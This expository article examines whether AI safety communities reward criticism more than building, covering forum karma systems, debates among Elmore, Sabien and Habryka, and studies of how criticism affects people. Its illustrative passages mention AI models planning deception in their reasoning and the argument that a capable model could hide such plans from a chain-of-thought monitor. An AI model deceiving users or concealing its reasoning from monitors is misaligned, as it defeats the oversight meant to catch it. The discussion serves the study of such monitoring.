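# Criticism, meta-work and building in AI safety research

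## Object-level work, meta-work and criticism in AI safety

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing large unintended harm. Much of it is alignment research, which tries to get a system to pursue the goals its developers intended, and to keep doing so once it is more capable than the people checking it. The field is young. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, estimated in 2026 that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. People in the field disagree about how to treat one another's ideas, and about how much of their effort should go into criticism and strategy rather than building and testing things. The disagreement is hard to follow without a few terms, most of which people use loosely.

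### Work on the problem and work about the work

Object-level work is work on the problem itself, such as proposing, building or testing a method for making AI systems safe. Chain-of-thought monitoring is an example. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers monitor that text to catch a model planning to deceive someone. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists 17 papers and posts on this method.

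Meta-work is work about AI safety work, such as strategy, prioritisation, recruiting, fundraising and debate over how the community should behave. The part that involves recruiting, training and funding people to do object-level work is called field-building. BlueDot Impact, for instance, runs courses on AI safety and helps its students find jobs in the field. According to 80,000 Hours, it has reached more than 7,000 people with a staff of seven.

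The terms "object-level" and "meta-level" come from a more general distinction between levels of abstraction. LessWrong's *Object level and Meta level* gives the greenhouse effect as an object-level reason to care about climate change, and the agreement of most scientists as a meta-level reason. In its second example, which is closer to the sense used here, planning a project is object-level, while taking a course in project management is more meta.

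The border between object-level work and meta-work is blurry in practice. An academic who runs experiments and trains students does both. Headcounts don't separate the two well either. Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work. The non-technical figure includes policy research and advocacy, much of which is object-level work because it addresses the problem directly. The technical figure includes the staff of MATS, a research training fellowship, and of Constellation, which runs a shared workspace, though 80,000 Hours lists both organizations as field-building.

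Crowding out happens when one activity reduces another by taking its time, status, money or people. For example, meta-work crowds out object-level work if a researcher spends the spring arguing about how community members should vote on each other's posts, and the monitoring experiment they would otherwise have run never happens. A change of job is not enough to show crowding out. 80,000 Hours describes people who left promising technical research for field-building and, in its judgement, did more good there. If someone leaves research and brings three other people into it, the amount of research has probably gone up. People also move from field-building into research. Most participants so far in the Pathfinder Fellowship, a programme for people who build university AI safety groups, have gone on to research roles.

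*How meta should AI safety be?*, a note on the personal wiki Issawiki, describes going back and forth between two approaches. One is to make the path into the field pleasant and trust that better work will follow. The other is a "dogged focus on object level", on the grounds that time is short and capable people are few.

### Three forums

Much of the field's public argument takes place on three connected websites. The oldest is LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, and his writing attracted readers who cared about both rationality and AI. LessWrong's FAQ lists this as one reason the site has so much AI material.

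Anyone can open an account, publish posts and comment on other people's. Readers vote on both posts and comments. The site's staff ask them to upvote to mean "I want to see more of this" and downvote to mean the reverse. The votes add up to a score called karma, and a user's karma is the total for everything they have written. Posts with more karma stay near the top of the front page for longer. Users with more karma also cast heavier votes, so established members have more say than newcomers over what other people read.

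The LessWrong team also runs the AI Alignment Forum, which is meant for researchers. It replaced a smaller site, the Agent Foundations Forum, and opened under its present name in October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. It shares a database with LessWrong, and everything posted on it also appears there. In the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), the forum's staff estimated that it had roughly 50 to 100 members, who can post without review and promote other people's writing from LessWrong. Professional alignment researchers are not guaranteed membership. Non-members can submit a post for review, or publish on LessWrong, where a member may choose to promote it.

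The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. It opened in 2014 with the support of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry. Its posts cover AI safety, other causes such as animal welfare, and, quite often, the movement itself. Its karma system resembles LessWrong's, with stronger votes for users who have more karma. A newcomer's strongest vote is worth one point, a user with 1,000 karma can give six, and the maximum is 16, according to the EA Forum's *Vote strength*. Readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. This vote does not affect karma or ranking, according to the forum's guidance, so a reader can reward a well-argued objection while disagreeing with it.

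The people who run the EA Forum have mixed feelings about which posts get upvoted. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Sarah Cheng (2026) regretted that drama draws the most engagement and produces the worst comment sections. In *The Featured page*, Cheng's successor, Toby Tremlett (2026), announced a new front page that leaves out nearly all posts about the community. Tremlett reasoned that such posts already get plenty of karma and comments, partly because readers find them easier to respond to than object-level posts.

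Early alignment research consisted largely of posts and replies of this sort, because the systems that worried researchers did not exist and there were few capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Someone with an idea for controlling a superhuman system couldn't run it, but they could write it down and other people could look for cases in which it would fail. For many proposals of that period, this criticism was the only test available. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum planned around this. They explained in its launch statement that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that a forum offered faster and more thorough peer review.

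The shortage of systems may not explain everything. Strong open-source Go programs existed from 2017, for example, and safety researchers could have looked for weaknesses in them several years before they did.

Experiments have since become the main form of the work. Replying to a reader's question, McAleese wrote that the largest share of technical staff work on empirical topics, such as the alignment of language models and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The *Shallow review* lists 57 outputs under red-teaming, in which researchers attack current models to see what they do, and 10 under agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of agency, which occupied much of the early discussion. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly capture work that is easy to publish, so small differences between entries mean little,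 but this difference is large.

### Four things people call criticism

From here on, a proposal is any positive claim, plan, method or project that someone puts forward for others to judge. Criticism is a public statement that a proposal is wrong, unclear, incomplete or not worth doing. Everyday usage is even broader, so an invented example helps to distinguish the different things people call criticism.

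Suppose a researcher posts a plan for catching deceptive AI models. A small model, the monitor, would read a larger model's written reasoning and flag any passage where the larger model plans to mislead its user. The researcher tests the monitor on 100 deceptive transcripts, and it flags 90.

One commenter reports an error in the post. Sixty of the 100 transcripts were also in the data that the researcher used to train the monitor, and the monitor flagged all sixty. It flagged thirty of the forty it had not seen before, so the relevant figure is 75%, not the 90% given in the post. Anyone with the data can check this, which should settle most of the disagreement.

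Another commenter asks the author to clarify whether "mislead" covers a model that writes nothing false but leaves out a fact the user needs. The author may be able to answer in a sentence. But she may also realize that she never decided, in which case she probably labelled her transcripts inconsistently, which is a bigger problem than an unclear post.

Someone else accepts every number and argues that the project is not worth doing. This commenter says that a model capable of dangerous deception will learn to keep its plans out of the text, so the monitor will catch only models that pose little danger. The author would do better, on this view, to spend the year on methods that examine a model's internal workings. Rerunning the trial can't settle this, because the objection rests on a forecast about future systems and a comparison with other ways to spend the year. The author could reasonably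 grant that the forecast is plausible and still carry on. Dropping the project would save her a year if the commenter is right, but would deprive the field of a useful tool if the commenter is wrong.

The last commenter writes that only someone who had never thought seriously about alignment could have posted this, and that it is embarrassing to see it on the site. This comment expresses contempt and makes no checkable claim about the monitor. It falls outside the definition of criticism above, though its author would probably call it criticism and its target might too.

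Real comments mix criticism of the work with contempt for the person who did it. The person who found the sixty duplicated transcripts may add a sneer, but that doesn't change whether the arithmetic is right. A comment can also be blunt without being contemptuous. "This result comes from your training data and you should withdraw it" is harsh about the post without judging the person who wrote it.

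Forum staff make some of the same distinctions when they advise newcomers. LessWrong's staff ask commenters who disagree with someone to work out what that person is thinking before assuming the person is "dumb or evil". In the EA Forum's *New start here* (2026), Tremlett advises newcomers to begin with a comment that asks a question, kindly rebuts a point, extends the argument or thanks the author. Commenters who follow this advice can still tell an author, politely, that her project isn't worth the time it would take.

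### False acceptance and false rejection

People who judge proposals can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is adopting an unsound proposal, and false rejection is dropping a sound one or never making it. For example, a researcher might propose a monitor to detect deceptive models. If an AI company relies on the monitor and it fails to detect them, that is a false acceptance. If the researcher gives up after reading comments on the proposal, and the monitor would have worked, that is a false rejection.

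Stricter standards usually reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. Some people openly accept this tradeoff. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ described the site as a place where researchers can trust that everything they read will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives". False rejections do less harm there than they might, because a post that no member promotes can still appear on LessWrong, where anyone can find it.

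False acceptance of a method tends to leave evidence, because the method fails, the people who relied on it notice, and someone writes up what happened. In AI safety the evidence may come late, since a method can work on today's models and fail on much more capable ones, but researchers still have a method to examine.

False rejection is much harder to see. When an author abandons a proposal after a public argument, the post usually survives, and a later researcher can revive it. LessWrong also displays posts that its moderators have rejected, so outsiders can question those decisions, and Cheng would like the EA Forum to do the same. But when someone reads twenty comment threads, imagines the replies to her own idea and closes the draft, the idea leaves no public record. Nobody can test whether it was sound or count how many others were dropped the same way.

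A community that learns only from the errors it can see will tend to tighten its standards, because each visible failure is a reason for more scrutiny and nobody notices the proposals that were never made. This also makes it very hard to disprove the claim that critics have scared off a generation of good ideas.

Some people in AI safety say their community rewards finding flaws, debating strategy and predicting failure more than it rewards building and testing. They think this causes the field to lose sound proposals and the people who would have made them.

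Others respond that a flawed plan for a powerful AI system could fail catastrophically, and that the plan's author is the person least likely to see why. They therefore consider harsh criticism essential, however unpleasant it is to receive.

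## The claim that finding flaws is rewarded more than building

The complaint that AI safety rewards flaw-finding more than building comes from several writers, none of whom gives the whole argument. Pieced together from their posts, it runs roughly like this:

1. A criticism takes less time to write than an adequate answer.
2. The critic can drop the exchange at any point, but the author feels a duty to reply.
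3. Critics gain standing, or at least keep it, while people who build things put theirs at risk.
4. People do more of what their community rewards and less of what it punishes.
5. So people make fewer proposals than they otherwise would.
6. The field loses more from the missing proposals than it gains from the errors that critics catch.

Someone could accept the first five steps and still be happy with the result. If most of the proposals people held back were bad, the critics saved everybody some time.

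Much of this argument comes from *Criticism is sanctified in EA* (2024) by Holly Elmore, who has run the American branch of the PauseAI campaign. Elmore argued that effective altruists and LessWrong readers treat criticism as good in itself, when they should ask what it achieves, as they would of a charity. In *Killing Socrates* (2023), Duncan Sabien compared LessWrong's most persistent critics to Socrates, who in Sabien's account won arguments by attacking every position without defending any.

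### The time it takes to answer

Effort asymmetry here means the gap between the time it takes to write a criticism and the time it takes to answer it adequately. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, estimated this gap in 2025 while explaining why he was banning a prolific critic from the site. His best guess was that an answer most readers will accept takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. At that ratio, if six commenters each spend ten minutes criticizing a post, for a total of one hour, the author needs five hours to reply.

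Pointing out a gap is usually easier than filling it. In one of Sabien's examples, someone complains that a behaviour is annoying, and a critic asks them to define "annoying". The question takes seconds to type, but writing a definition that the critic can't question further could take all afternoon.

Habryka thought the ratio was harmless among people who trust each other. He worried that without that trust, a hostile commenter can wear down almost any author, however good their work is, by constantly asking questions that take little effort to ask.

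One LessWrong user objected that an author who is wrong can just write "you're right", which takes no time. That reply would be enough for the researcher in the earlier example whose test included sixty transcripts from the training data. But an author who is right has to show why the criticism fails, and if the criticism is vague, she first has to work out what it means. Responding therefore takes the most work when a sound proposal attracts mistaken criticism, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that criticism weeds out weak work.

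Habryka's estimated ratio covers only writing, so it also leaves out the time people spend checking. Whoever found the sixty duplicated transcripts had to compare two data sets before writing a two-sentence comment. An author can put a false statistic in a single line, and a reader may need a whole evening to trace it. Habryka gave no measurements to support his estimate.

### Who can walk away

Habryka pointed out that nobody blames a commenter for going quiet, whereas a post's author usually feels responsible for addressing objections to it. Sabien added that critics tend to take an author's silence as a sign that the author had no answer, overlooking the possibility that the question wasn't worth the time.

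Elmore suggested that authors find it hard to ignore critics because onlookers can see an unanswered objection but not the work that replying would displace, such as writing a grant application. She compared this to a donor who stops giving to Make-a-Wish, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children, and gives to a malaria charity instead. Onlookers notice what the sick children lose but don't work out how much the malaria charity can do with the money. She also said that an urge to defend oneself, which she calls the "hot spikies", makes replying feel like important work when it often isn't.

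It may be that authors have no such duty and only need to be told so. LessWrong's moderators have said that authors don't have to answer every question. Elmore ended her post by announcing that she would very likely not engage with the comments, and it received 306 karma anyway. (She did reply at least once, to say that the trouble was bad conversation and misplaced values, and that her hurt feelings were beside the point.)

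Habryka responded that most authors have never seen the moderators' statement and never will. A pointed question under a post looks to a new reader like one that deserves an answer. If he is right, authors do feel a duty to reply, but a forum could reduce that feeling without discouraging any criticism. Ebenezer Dukakis, replying to Elmore, argued that because anyone can write a critique of anything, readers should stop treating a critique as bad news in itself and ask whether it is stronger than the one they would expect of an average project.

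### Whether critics gain standing

Elmore wrote that "the only truly safe position in EA/rationality is as a gadfly", meaning a persistent critic. She was building on a note by Lizka, who had worked on the EA Forum at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Lizka observed that people who lead projects or speak in public expose themselves to a lot of stressful criticism and get too little appreciation for doing so. In a part of the note that Elmore did not quote, Lizka also wrote that useful criticism tends to be scarce because people fear repercussions.

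A commenter called ethai went further than Elmore and claimed that critics gain more social capital than the people who do things. In ethai's experience, an established critic can easily shut down a small new project and then becomes hard to criticise. Ethai named no examples, saying that the critics had more social capital and could retaliate. Without examples the claim can't be checked, though ethai's reluctance is a small sign that criticising well-placed people feels dangerous.

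Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing LessWrong contributor, thinks criticism is a thankless job. Suppose a reader spots what may be a fatal flaw in an ordinary post. If the reader is right, other people downvote the post and soon forget both it and the comment. If the reader has misunderstood something, the embarrassing comment stays up under the post. Either way, the reader has spent time and may have annoyed the author. An author, by contrast, can become known for a good idea that people reread for years. Wei Dai therefore expected that discouraging quick, low-effort criticism would reduce the amount of criticism on LessWrong without improving its quality.

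Habryka replied that most of this also applies to writing posts, which can take a lot of work and earn only scorn. He agreed that comments are easy to forget, but said critics can solve this by turning a good comment into a post. At the time, the second most upvoted post in LessWrong's history was Paul Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. Christiano was already one of the best-known alignment researchers, so the post's success doesn't show that someone could make a name by criticism alone.

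Ben Millwood made a similar point about effective altruism in reply to Elmore. The most prestigious people Millwood could think of had all gained their prestige by doing things rather than criticising. Ethai answered that the obvious examples did something long ago, so they are weak evidence of what the community rewards now. This is a fair reply, since people keep deferring to founders for years, but ethai offered no recent counterexample.

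Gadflies are not especially safe either. RobertM, another commenter on Elmore's post, pointed out that LessWrong's administrators and users had spent hundreds of hours arguing with one such critic, and that moderators had acted against him more than once. Habryka later banned him.

Wei Dai and Elmore may be thinking of different people. A reader who spends one evening refuting one post probably gets nothing for it. Someone who leaves hundreds of sharp comments may earn a reputation, and with no project of their own, they give other critics little to attack. So critics plausibly risk less than builders. The stronger claim, that they gain more, rests on a few people's impressions, and others in the same threads had the opposite impression.

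### Whether people respond by building less

Sabien argues that people follow incentives, so if a community gives as much credit for criticising as for building, and criticising is easier, more people will criticise and fewer will build. In this view, one Socrates is good for a community because somebody has to point out obvious problems that others won't mention. But it harms the community when newcomers imitate the critic because they think that is how serious people behave.

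Sabien expects the damage to compound. Suppose twenty critics divide their attention among a hundred authors. If the twenty most sensitive authors quit, the other eighty each receive a quarter more criticism, so some of them quit too. Sabien calls this evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. He thinks a steady arrival of people worried about AI can slow the process but can't stop or reverse it.

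The arithmetic assumes that critics stay, but they might leave too, either because there is less to criticise or because they also find the comments unpleasant. New authors also arrive, and if enough of them don't mind blunt comments, a forum can lose many of its old writers and still publish as much as before.

*Killing Socrates* grew out of a comment by the LessWrong user Vaniver. During a slow period on the site, some commenters proposed treating authors more harshly so that they would produce better work. When Vaniver asked authors what would get them to write more, they said that harsh comments were a major drawback of posting. Former authors complained most often about a commenter who did not write posts.

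Vaniver doesn't say how many authors gave this answer. They may also have had other reasons for stopping that are less satisfying to report, such as a new job or a lack of ideas. Still, Vaniver asked the people concerned, which most participants in this argument have not done. Psychologists have tested how criticism affects the people who receive it, but neither Vaniver nor Sabien draws on those experiments.

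The first reply to *Killing Socrates* came from someone who had co-founded a summer programme linked to the rationality community and left after two years, tired of critics who did not help. They then built a second programme with people who had never heard of the community, received help and respect, and never worked for the rationalists again. They admitted that the story was simplified and that they had been far from a perfect director. The first programme survived their departure, and the second might not exist if they had stayed.

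Millwood also questioned what anyone can learn from reading a forum, since most of the criticism in effective altruism happens on the EA Forum and most of the building happens elsewhere. People who run charities or train models do so at work and may never post about it, while people who object to a charity have few better places to say so. Someone who knows the movement mainly through the forum will therefore see a lot of criticism and very little building, even if the balance between them is healthy.

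This is a strong objection to any argument based on how critical the forums feel. It is weaker against Vaniver's evidence, which came from asking authors, and in cases where the posts themselves are the work, as they were for much early alignment research. An alignment researcher who stopped posting in 2015 may well have stopped proposing things altogether.

Elmore and Sabien both published their complaints while the field was growing rapidly, by 80,000 Hours' estimate. Growth on that scale makes it unlikely that the community is driving out builders faster than it can replace them. But the field also received much more money and public attention over the same period, and it might have grown even faster with gentler critics.

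### Whether the missing proposals were worth more than the errors

Elmore's case for the last step is that the harm done by criticism is easy to miss. The critic may be wrong, or may be right about something too small to justify the interruption. Some critics want to keep newcomers out of their area. A builder who gives in to a bad objection looks virtuous for listening, and nobody tracks what she would have done otherwise. This is the problem of false rejection again, and it also weakens Elmore's case. If nobody tracks the lost projects, Elmore can't know that losing them did more harm than the mistakes critics prevented would have done.

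Another EA Forum user asked what public criticism of small projects, mostly those with fewer than ten staff, has achieved. The user could find almost no examples in which it had clearly led to a significant improvement. Almost all such projects also have little capacity to do harm, so catching their mistakes is worth less. This argument is reasonable for a podcast or a local discussion group, but it applies less well to a method that an AI company might rely on to control a powerful model, even if only two people developed it.

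Someone writing as titotal gave the main reply to Elmore, arguing that forum posts lack the checks used elsewhere, such as peer review in science, fact-checkers in journalism, and Wikipedia's requirement of a source for each claim. A post's main safeguard is a reader who notices an error and bothers to comment on it. If the community stops giving such readers special encouragement, titotal argued, false claims will become accepted and influence decisions about millions of dollars.

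Lorenzo Buonanno, also commenting on Elmore's post, denied that higher standards for criticism would leave the movement defenceless. Buonanno argued that if people tolerate needless personal attacks, nobody will propose anything except the status quo, and organisations will stop explaining what they do. Buonanno gave three recent examples of people publishing less. Dustin Moskovitz, a major funder of effective altruism, reported writing less on the forum because of attacks. The Happier Lives Institute had stopped publishing its criticism of the charity evaluator GiveWell, partly because of personal attacks. An anonymous account called Omega had stopped publishing criticism of AI safety organisations, partly because people who disagreed with it assumed bad faith.

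Two of those three were critics. Hostility seems to drive away the people who find errors as well as the people who build, so a forum that tolerates it may get fewer proposals and also miss more mistakes. Buonanno quoted an earlier comment by Aaron Gertler, who thought the forum's average comment should be slightly more critical and its average critical comment kinder, but admitted that a push for kindness might reduce the amount of criticism.

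Sabien would like critics to help finish half-baked ideas instead of shouting that someone is trying to poison everybody. A critic who spends 3,300 words explaining why part of a structure is wrong could use them to design a better part. One reader, who grew up under socialism, was wary of this. The authorities there welcomed "constructive criticism", but in practice nobody could complain without first designing a complete alternative that the authorities approved. Many people who can't build a bridge can see when one is cracked, and engineers would want to hear from them.

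Neither side has shown which loss is larger, and the answer probably depends a good deal on the project's size and the harm it could do.

### Small projects and large funders

A user called sapphire replied to Elmore by asking whom people were criticising. Sapphire thought effective altruists had been far too trusting of their leaders and funders and far too hard on ordinary members trying to do a good job. When sapphire applied for a grant from the Future Fund, the staff asked about risks that seemed extremely unlikely. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which financed the fund, was running an enormous fraud at the time.

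Ozzie Gooen, who has worked on both grantmaking and evaluation in effective altruism, described a similar pattern, mostly from personal experience. When GiveWell began rating global health charities, its staff were not friends with the people who ran them, but anyone evaluating an organisation that works on the long-term future is likely to meet its staff at the next conference. Funders are even harder to criticise, because there are few of them and they tend to agree with one another, so upsetting one can feel like being banned for life from the movement's senior jobs. Gooen knew many of the funders personally and still found them nerve-racking.

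Funders rarely criticise projects in public either. They usually decline to fund them, so applicants learn almost nothing about why. Gooen suspected that the people with the best information mostly keep quiet, and that the loudest critics are often people with little to lose and less inside knowledge. One commenter on Elmore's post, who knew privately about a number of disputes, said that in a reasonable fraction of them the loudest critic had an undisclosed conflict of interest, such as having lost a job or funding at the project or having split up with someone there.

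Not everyone finds powerful people so sensitive to criticism. A blogger who writes *Ineffective Altruism* told Gooen that effective altruists regularly invite him to speak at their events and read his criticisms to the end. Another reader thought that AI safety researchers ignored outside critics, and pointed to a short series on deceptive alignment by a well-qualified data scientist that had drawn only one or two thoughtful comments.

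If Gooen and sapphire are right, the claim that critics are safe and builders are exposed holds for small projects and fails for large ones. Criticizing a student's first post carries little risk, but criticizing the main funder of your own field may put your next job at risk. A general campaign for less criticism would then be a mistake, since it would protect funders who already get too little of it, while a campaign for more would fall mainly on newcomers. RobertM similarly thought that effective altruists paid too much attention to bad criticism and not enough to good criticism, and that the two errors don't cancel out.

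### What 17 people in the field called mistakes

These arguments come mostly from people who felt strongly enough to join a comment thread. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts, and their answers give some idea of what people say when nobody has raised the subject of criticism. He asked each, among other things, whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

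McLean chose the people he interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 pseudo-randomly, aiming for a range of opinions and backgrounds, seniority, and ease of contact. They included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several non-profits, along with a few academics. He also approached the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody there was available, which was unfortunate because many of the people he did interview criticised it.

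The most common complaint, from nine people, was that the field relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments for expecting disaster. Four made a similar complaint about the field's research, mostly its past research. Eight called the community too insular. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, and four said that too many people adopted the views of a few leaders instead of thinking for themselves.

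The published summary does not include the complaint that critics get more credit than builders. The closest comment came from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who thought the AI safety company Conjecture was wrong to argue against sensible policies for not going far enough. A handful of the 17 interviewees also complained about the amount of meta-work, including the interview project itself, because they believed people in AI safety already spent too much time thinking about theories of impact, or accounts of how their work is supposed to help.

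The worry about theory gives the reward argument some support, since a field that tests too little builds too little. But a theorist who designs an idealised model of an agent is making a proposal, however abstract, not criticising anyone. Several other answers amount to requests for more criticism. Two people wanted closer ties with academia, and one reason given was that posts on LessWrong get less peer review. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind worried about hero worship. Adam Gleave, who runs the research non-profit FAR AI, said that people shouldn't be afraid to criticise companies that do too little for safety.

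Little can be concluded from the missing complaint. McLean warned that people who didn't mention a view might still hold it, and one of his 17 interviewees, Holly Elmore, is a good example. She spoke to him nine months before she published her post, and the summary records her objections to the community's insularity and to its hopes of gaining influence through back-room deals, but nothing from her about critics. McLean also chose senior people, all of whom had stayed in the field long enough to become established, so the interviews could not reach anyone who had decided not to make a proposal after reading the comments on other people's.

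## What experiments show about critics and the people they criticise

So far, the evidence about criticism has come mostly from people describing how it felt to write or receive it. Researchers have measured some of the same things outside alignment forums, among students reading book reviews, medical researchers judging grant proposals, commenters on news sites, Wikipedia editors and groups trying to solve a local problem. How far each result applies to LessWrong or the EA Forum depends on how closely the setting it came from resembles those forums.

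### Whether critics look clever

Elmore and the people who replied to her disagreed about whether critics gain standing. The best-known experiment on this is "Brilliant but Cruel", which the creativity researcher Teresa Amabile published in 1983. According to The Dish (2014), she showed 55 students excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews by the same reviewer, after removing the reviewer's name and altering the wording. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) adds that she made the reviews either favourable or unfavourable and ran two experiments. Participants thought the unfavourable reviewer was smarter but, according to the abstract quoted in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, less likeable.

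The same person wrote both reviews, so the result is hard to explain by a difference in writing skill. But 55 students is a small sample, and a direct replication is hard to find. The abstract also mentions earlier research with apparently contradictory results, which Amabile contrasted with her own method.

The students also couldn't check whether the unfavourable review was right. Someone reading a critical comment on LessWrong can read the post above it and the author's reply below it, and may know that the critic has been wrong before. Wei Dai worried about the lasting embarrassment of such mistakes. So the experiment is better evidence about the first impression a critic makes than about their reputation a year later.

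The likeability result matters because a critic whom people find clever but unpleasant may win arguments and still not be invited to join anyone's project. That would fit both Elmore's claim that gadflies are safe and Millwood's observation that the most prestigious effective altruists got their status by doing things.

Amabile thought her result helped explain why intellectually insecure people tend to be critical: they are trying to make a good impression. Progress Focused describes an earlier study with a similar finding, in which people who believed their audience had higher status than they did gave more negative ratings. If forum users behave like this, the harshest comments might come from newcomers who know that well-known researchers are reading. Sabien had a similar fear about newcomers who imitate critics.

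In a chapter of *A Festschrift for Teresa Amabile*, Justin Berg proposes that optimistic and benevolent judges may evaluate creative ideas more accurately than critical ones, and offers some initial evidence. If he is right, readers who defer to the harshest person in a thread because that person seems clever are often deferring to a less accurate judge.

### Whether reviewers follow bad scores more than good ones

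A critic can influence what other readers think of a proposal, even if the author never replies. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this in two real grant competitions at a large American medical school. One offered prizes of up to $1,000 for short proposals to solve health problems by computation. The other offered up to $50,000 each for research on microbes in the human body. Altogether, 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals.

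After giving a score, nearly all the reviewers saw a range of scores that they believed came from other experts but that the researchers had made up. Some reviewers saw scores lower than their own, some saw higher ones, and some in the second competition saw scores in the same range. Everyone could then revise their scores. The reviewers did not know who the applicants were, or who the other reviewers were supposed to be, so they had no reason to defer to a famous name.

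Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own reduced theirs by 0.76 points, on scales that went up to eight or nine, compared with reviewers who saw scores like their own. Reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. A small control group saw only their own scores again, and none of them changed their scores.

One reviewer gave a proposal a 5, then lowered it to a 3 after seeing made-up scores of 1 to 3. The reviewer explained that the applicants had not said how they would control for a major influence on gut bacteria, and that the clinical impact would be minimal. These objections may be sound, but they had not stopped the reviewer from giving a 5 a few minutes earlier. When reviewers explained their decisions, about 85% of comments from those who saw lower scores discussed the proposal itself, compared with 74% from those who saw higher scores and 62% from those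 who saw similar ones. Many in the last group just wrote that they were confident or that others agreed with them.

The difference between 0.76 and 0.45 probably exaggerates the effect of bad scores. Reviewers who started with a very high score could not be shown a higher one, and those who started with a very low score could not be shown a lower one, so the groups shown higher and lower scores differed from the start. Lane and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 430 reviews with middling scores, where reviewers could have been shown either. These reviewers lowered their scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. When they compared each reviewer's behaviour across several proposals, the gap widened again, to 0.91 against 0.51, but these estimates are much less precise. Reviewers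 clearly follow one another, but whether they follow criticism more than praise is less certain than the paper's title suggests.

The experiment resembles alignment research because the reviewers were judging work that nobody had done yet. The authors have usually laid out the strengths of a finished paper, and the reviewer's job is to find its weaknesses. With a proposal, neither side knows how good the work will be. Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists look for flaws in proposals anyway, out of habit. A LessWrong reader who sees a plan for controlling a future AI system, a low karma score and two sharp comments is in much the same position as these reviewers, except that the other readers on LessWrong are real.

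The way a funder combines scores can also count against unusual ideas. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that science agencies typically rank proposals by their average score, and that novel ideas are less likely to get high marks from everybody. For example, a proposal with scores of 9, 9 and 2 averages 6.7 and loses to one with three 7s, even though two of its three reviewers thought it was outstanding. Karma adds up votes instead of averaging them, but a divisive post still loses points that an inoffensive one would keep.

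### What downvotes do to the people who get them

Lane and colleagues could not see how criticism affects the person who receives it, because the applicants never learned about the invented scores. The largest body of data on that effect comes from news sites. For *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014), Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec obtained complete records of 42 million comments and 140 million votes on CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and Allkpop, which covers Korean entertainment.

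They wanted to compare people who had written equally good comments but received very different votes. They measured quality with a statistical model trained to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its wording alone. Then they paired commenters who had similar histories on the site and whose comments scored almost the same, but where one had done well in the voting and the other badly. On CNN this produced 35,640 pairs. Finally, they looked at each person's next three comments.

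Downvoted commenters got worse, while upvoted ones stayed about the same. Downvoted commenters also posted about 30% more often than before, compared with a 20% increase for upvoted commenters. People who received no votes posted about 15% less often and were the most likely to leave. In the week after a bad rating, commenters were also more likely to downvote other people.

This fits poorly with the claim that criticism makes people write less, since people on these sites wrote less when they got no response and more when they were downvoted. It also suggests a different harm from criticism, which is that people who get downvoted may stay and downvote others.

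There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The drop in quality was small, and the model measured quality only roughly. When Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate 171 comments, the model's scores explained only a quarter of the variation in their ratings. A "downvoted" comment could also still have mostly upvotes, because a comment counted as badly received if it fell in the bottom quarter for its site. On CNN, that meant about 73% upvotes or fewer. On Breitbart, where readers upvote nearly everything, the cut-off was 96%, so a comment with 19 upvotes out of 20 votes counted as badly received.

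Nobody assigned the votes at random, so people who got downvoted may have been angrier that week than the people they were matched with, in ways that the model could not detect. The matching may also have included some usually poor commenters on an unusually good day, whose next few comments would have looked worse however people voted. Pairing people by their past votes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

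The main difficulty in applying this to alignment research is that a news comment takes only a minute to write. An annoyed commenter can quickly write another, which counts as more output on a news site. An alignment researcher whose post took three weeks can't produce another that quickly, and any angry comments they write instead don't add to the field's supply of proposals.

### What happened to Wikipedia's editors

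Wikipedia is a better comparison, since its editors are building something together and any of them can undo, or revert, another's work. In *Don't Bite the Newbies*, Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011) studied 400,000 edits by different people, half of which had been reverted, leaving out reverts of vandalism. They compared what each editor did in the week before the edit with what they did in the four weeks after it.

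Editors whose work stood became more active over the next week, while reverted editors became a little less active. Other things being equal, a reverted editor had about half the odds of still editing eight weeks later. Reverts discouraged people in their first month on the site most. They took more than four weeks to recover, whereas those with over a year's experience recovered within two weeks. Editors recovered fairly quickly from a revert by another newcomer, but after a revert by a veteran they had not recovered by the end of the month. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl note that veterans may discourage people more, or may be better at spotting those who would not have contributed much anyway.

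But the editors who stayed did better work by Wikipedia's standards. Other people had been reverting about 11% of their edits, and that rate then fell by roughly four percentage points. The researchers also counted how many words each editor added and how many later revisions those words survived. By this measure, reverted editors, including those who quit, produced more lasting text than the comparison group. The researchers concluded that reverts did Wikipedia more good than harm.

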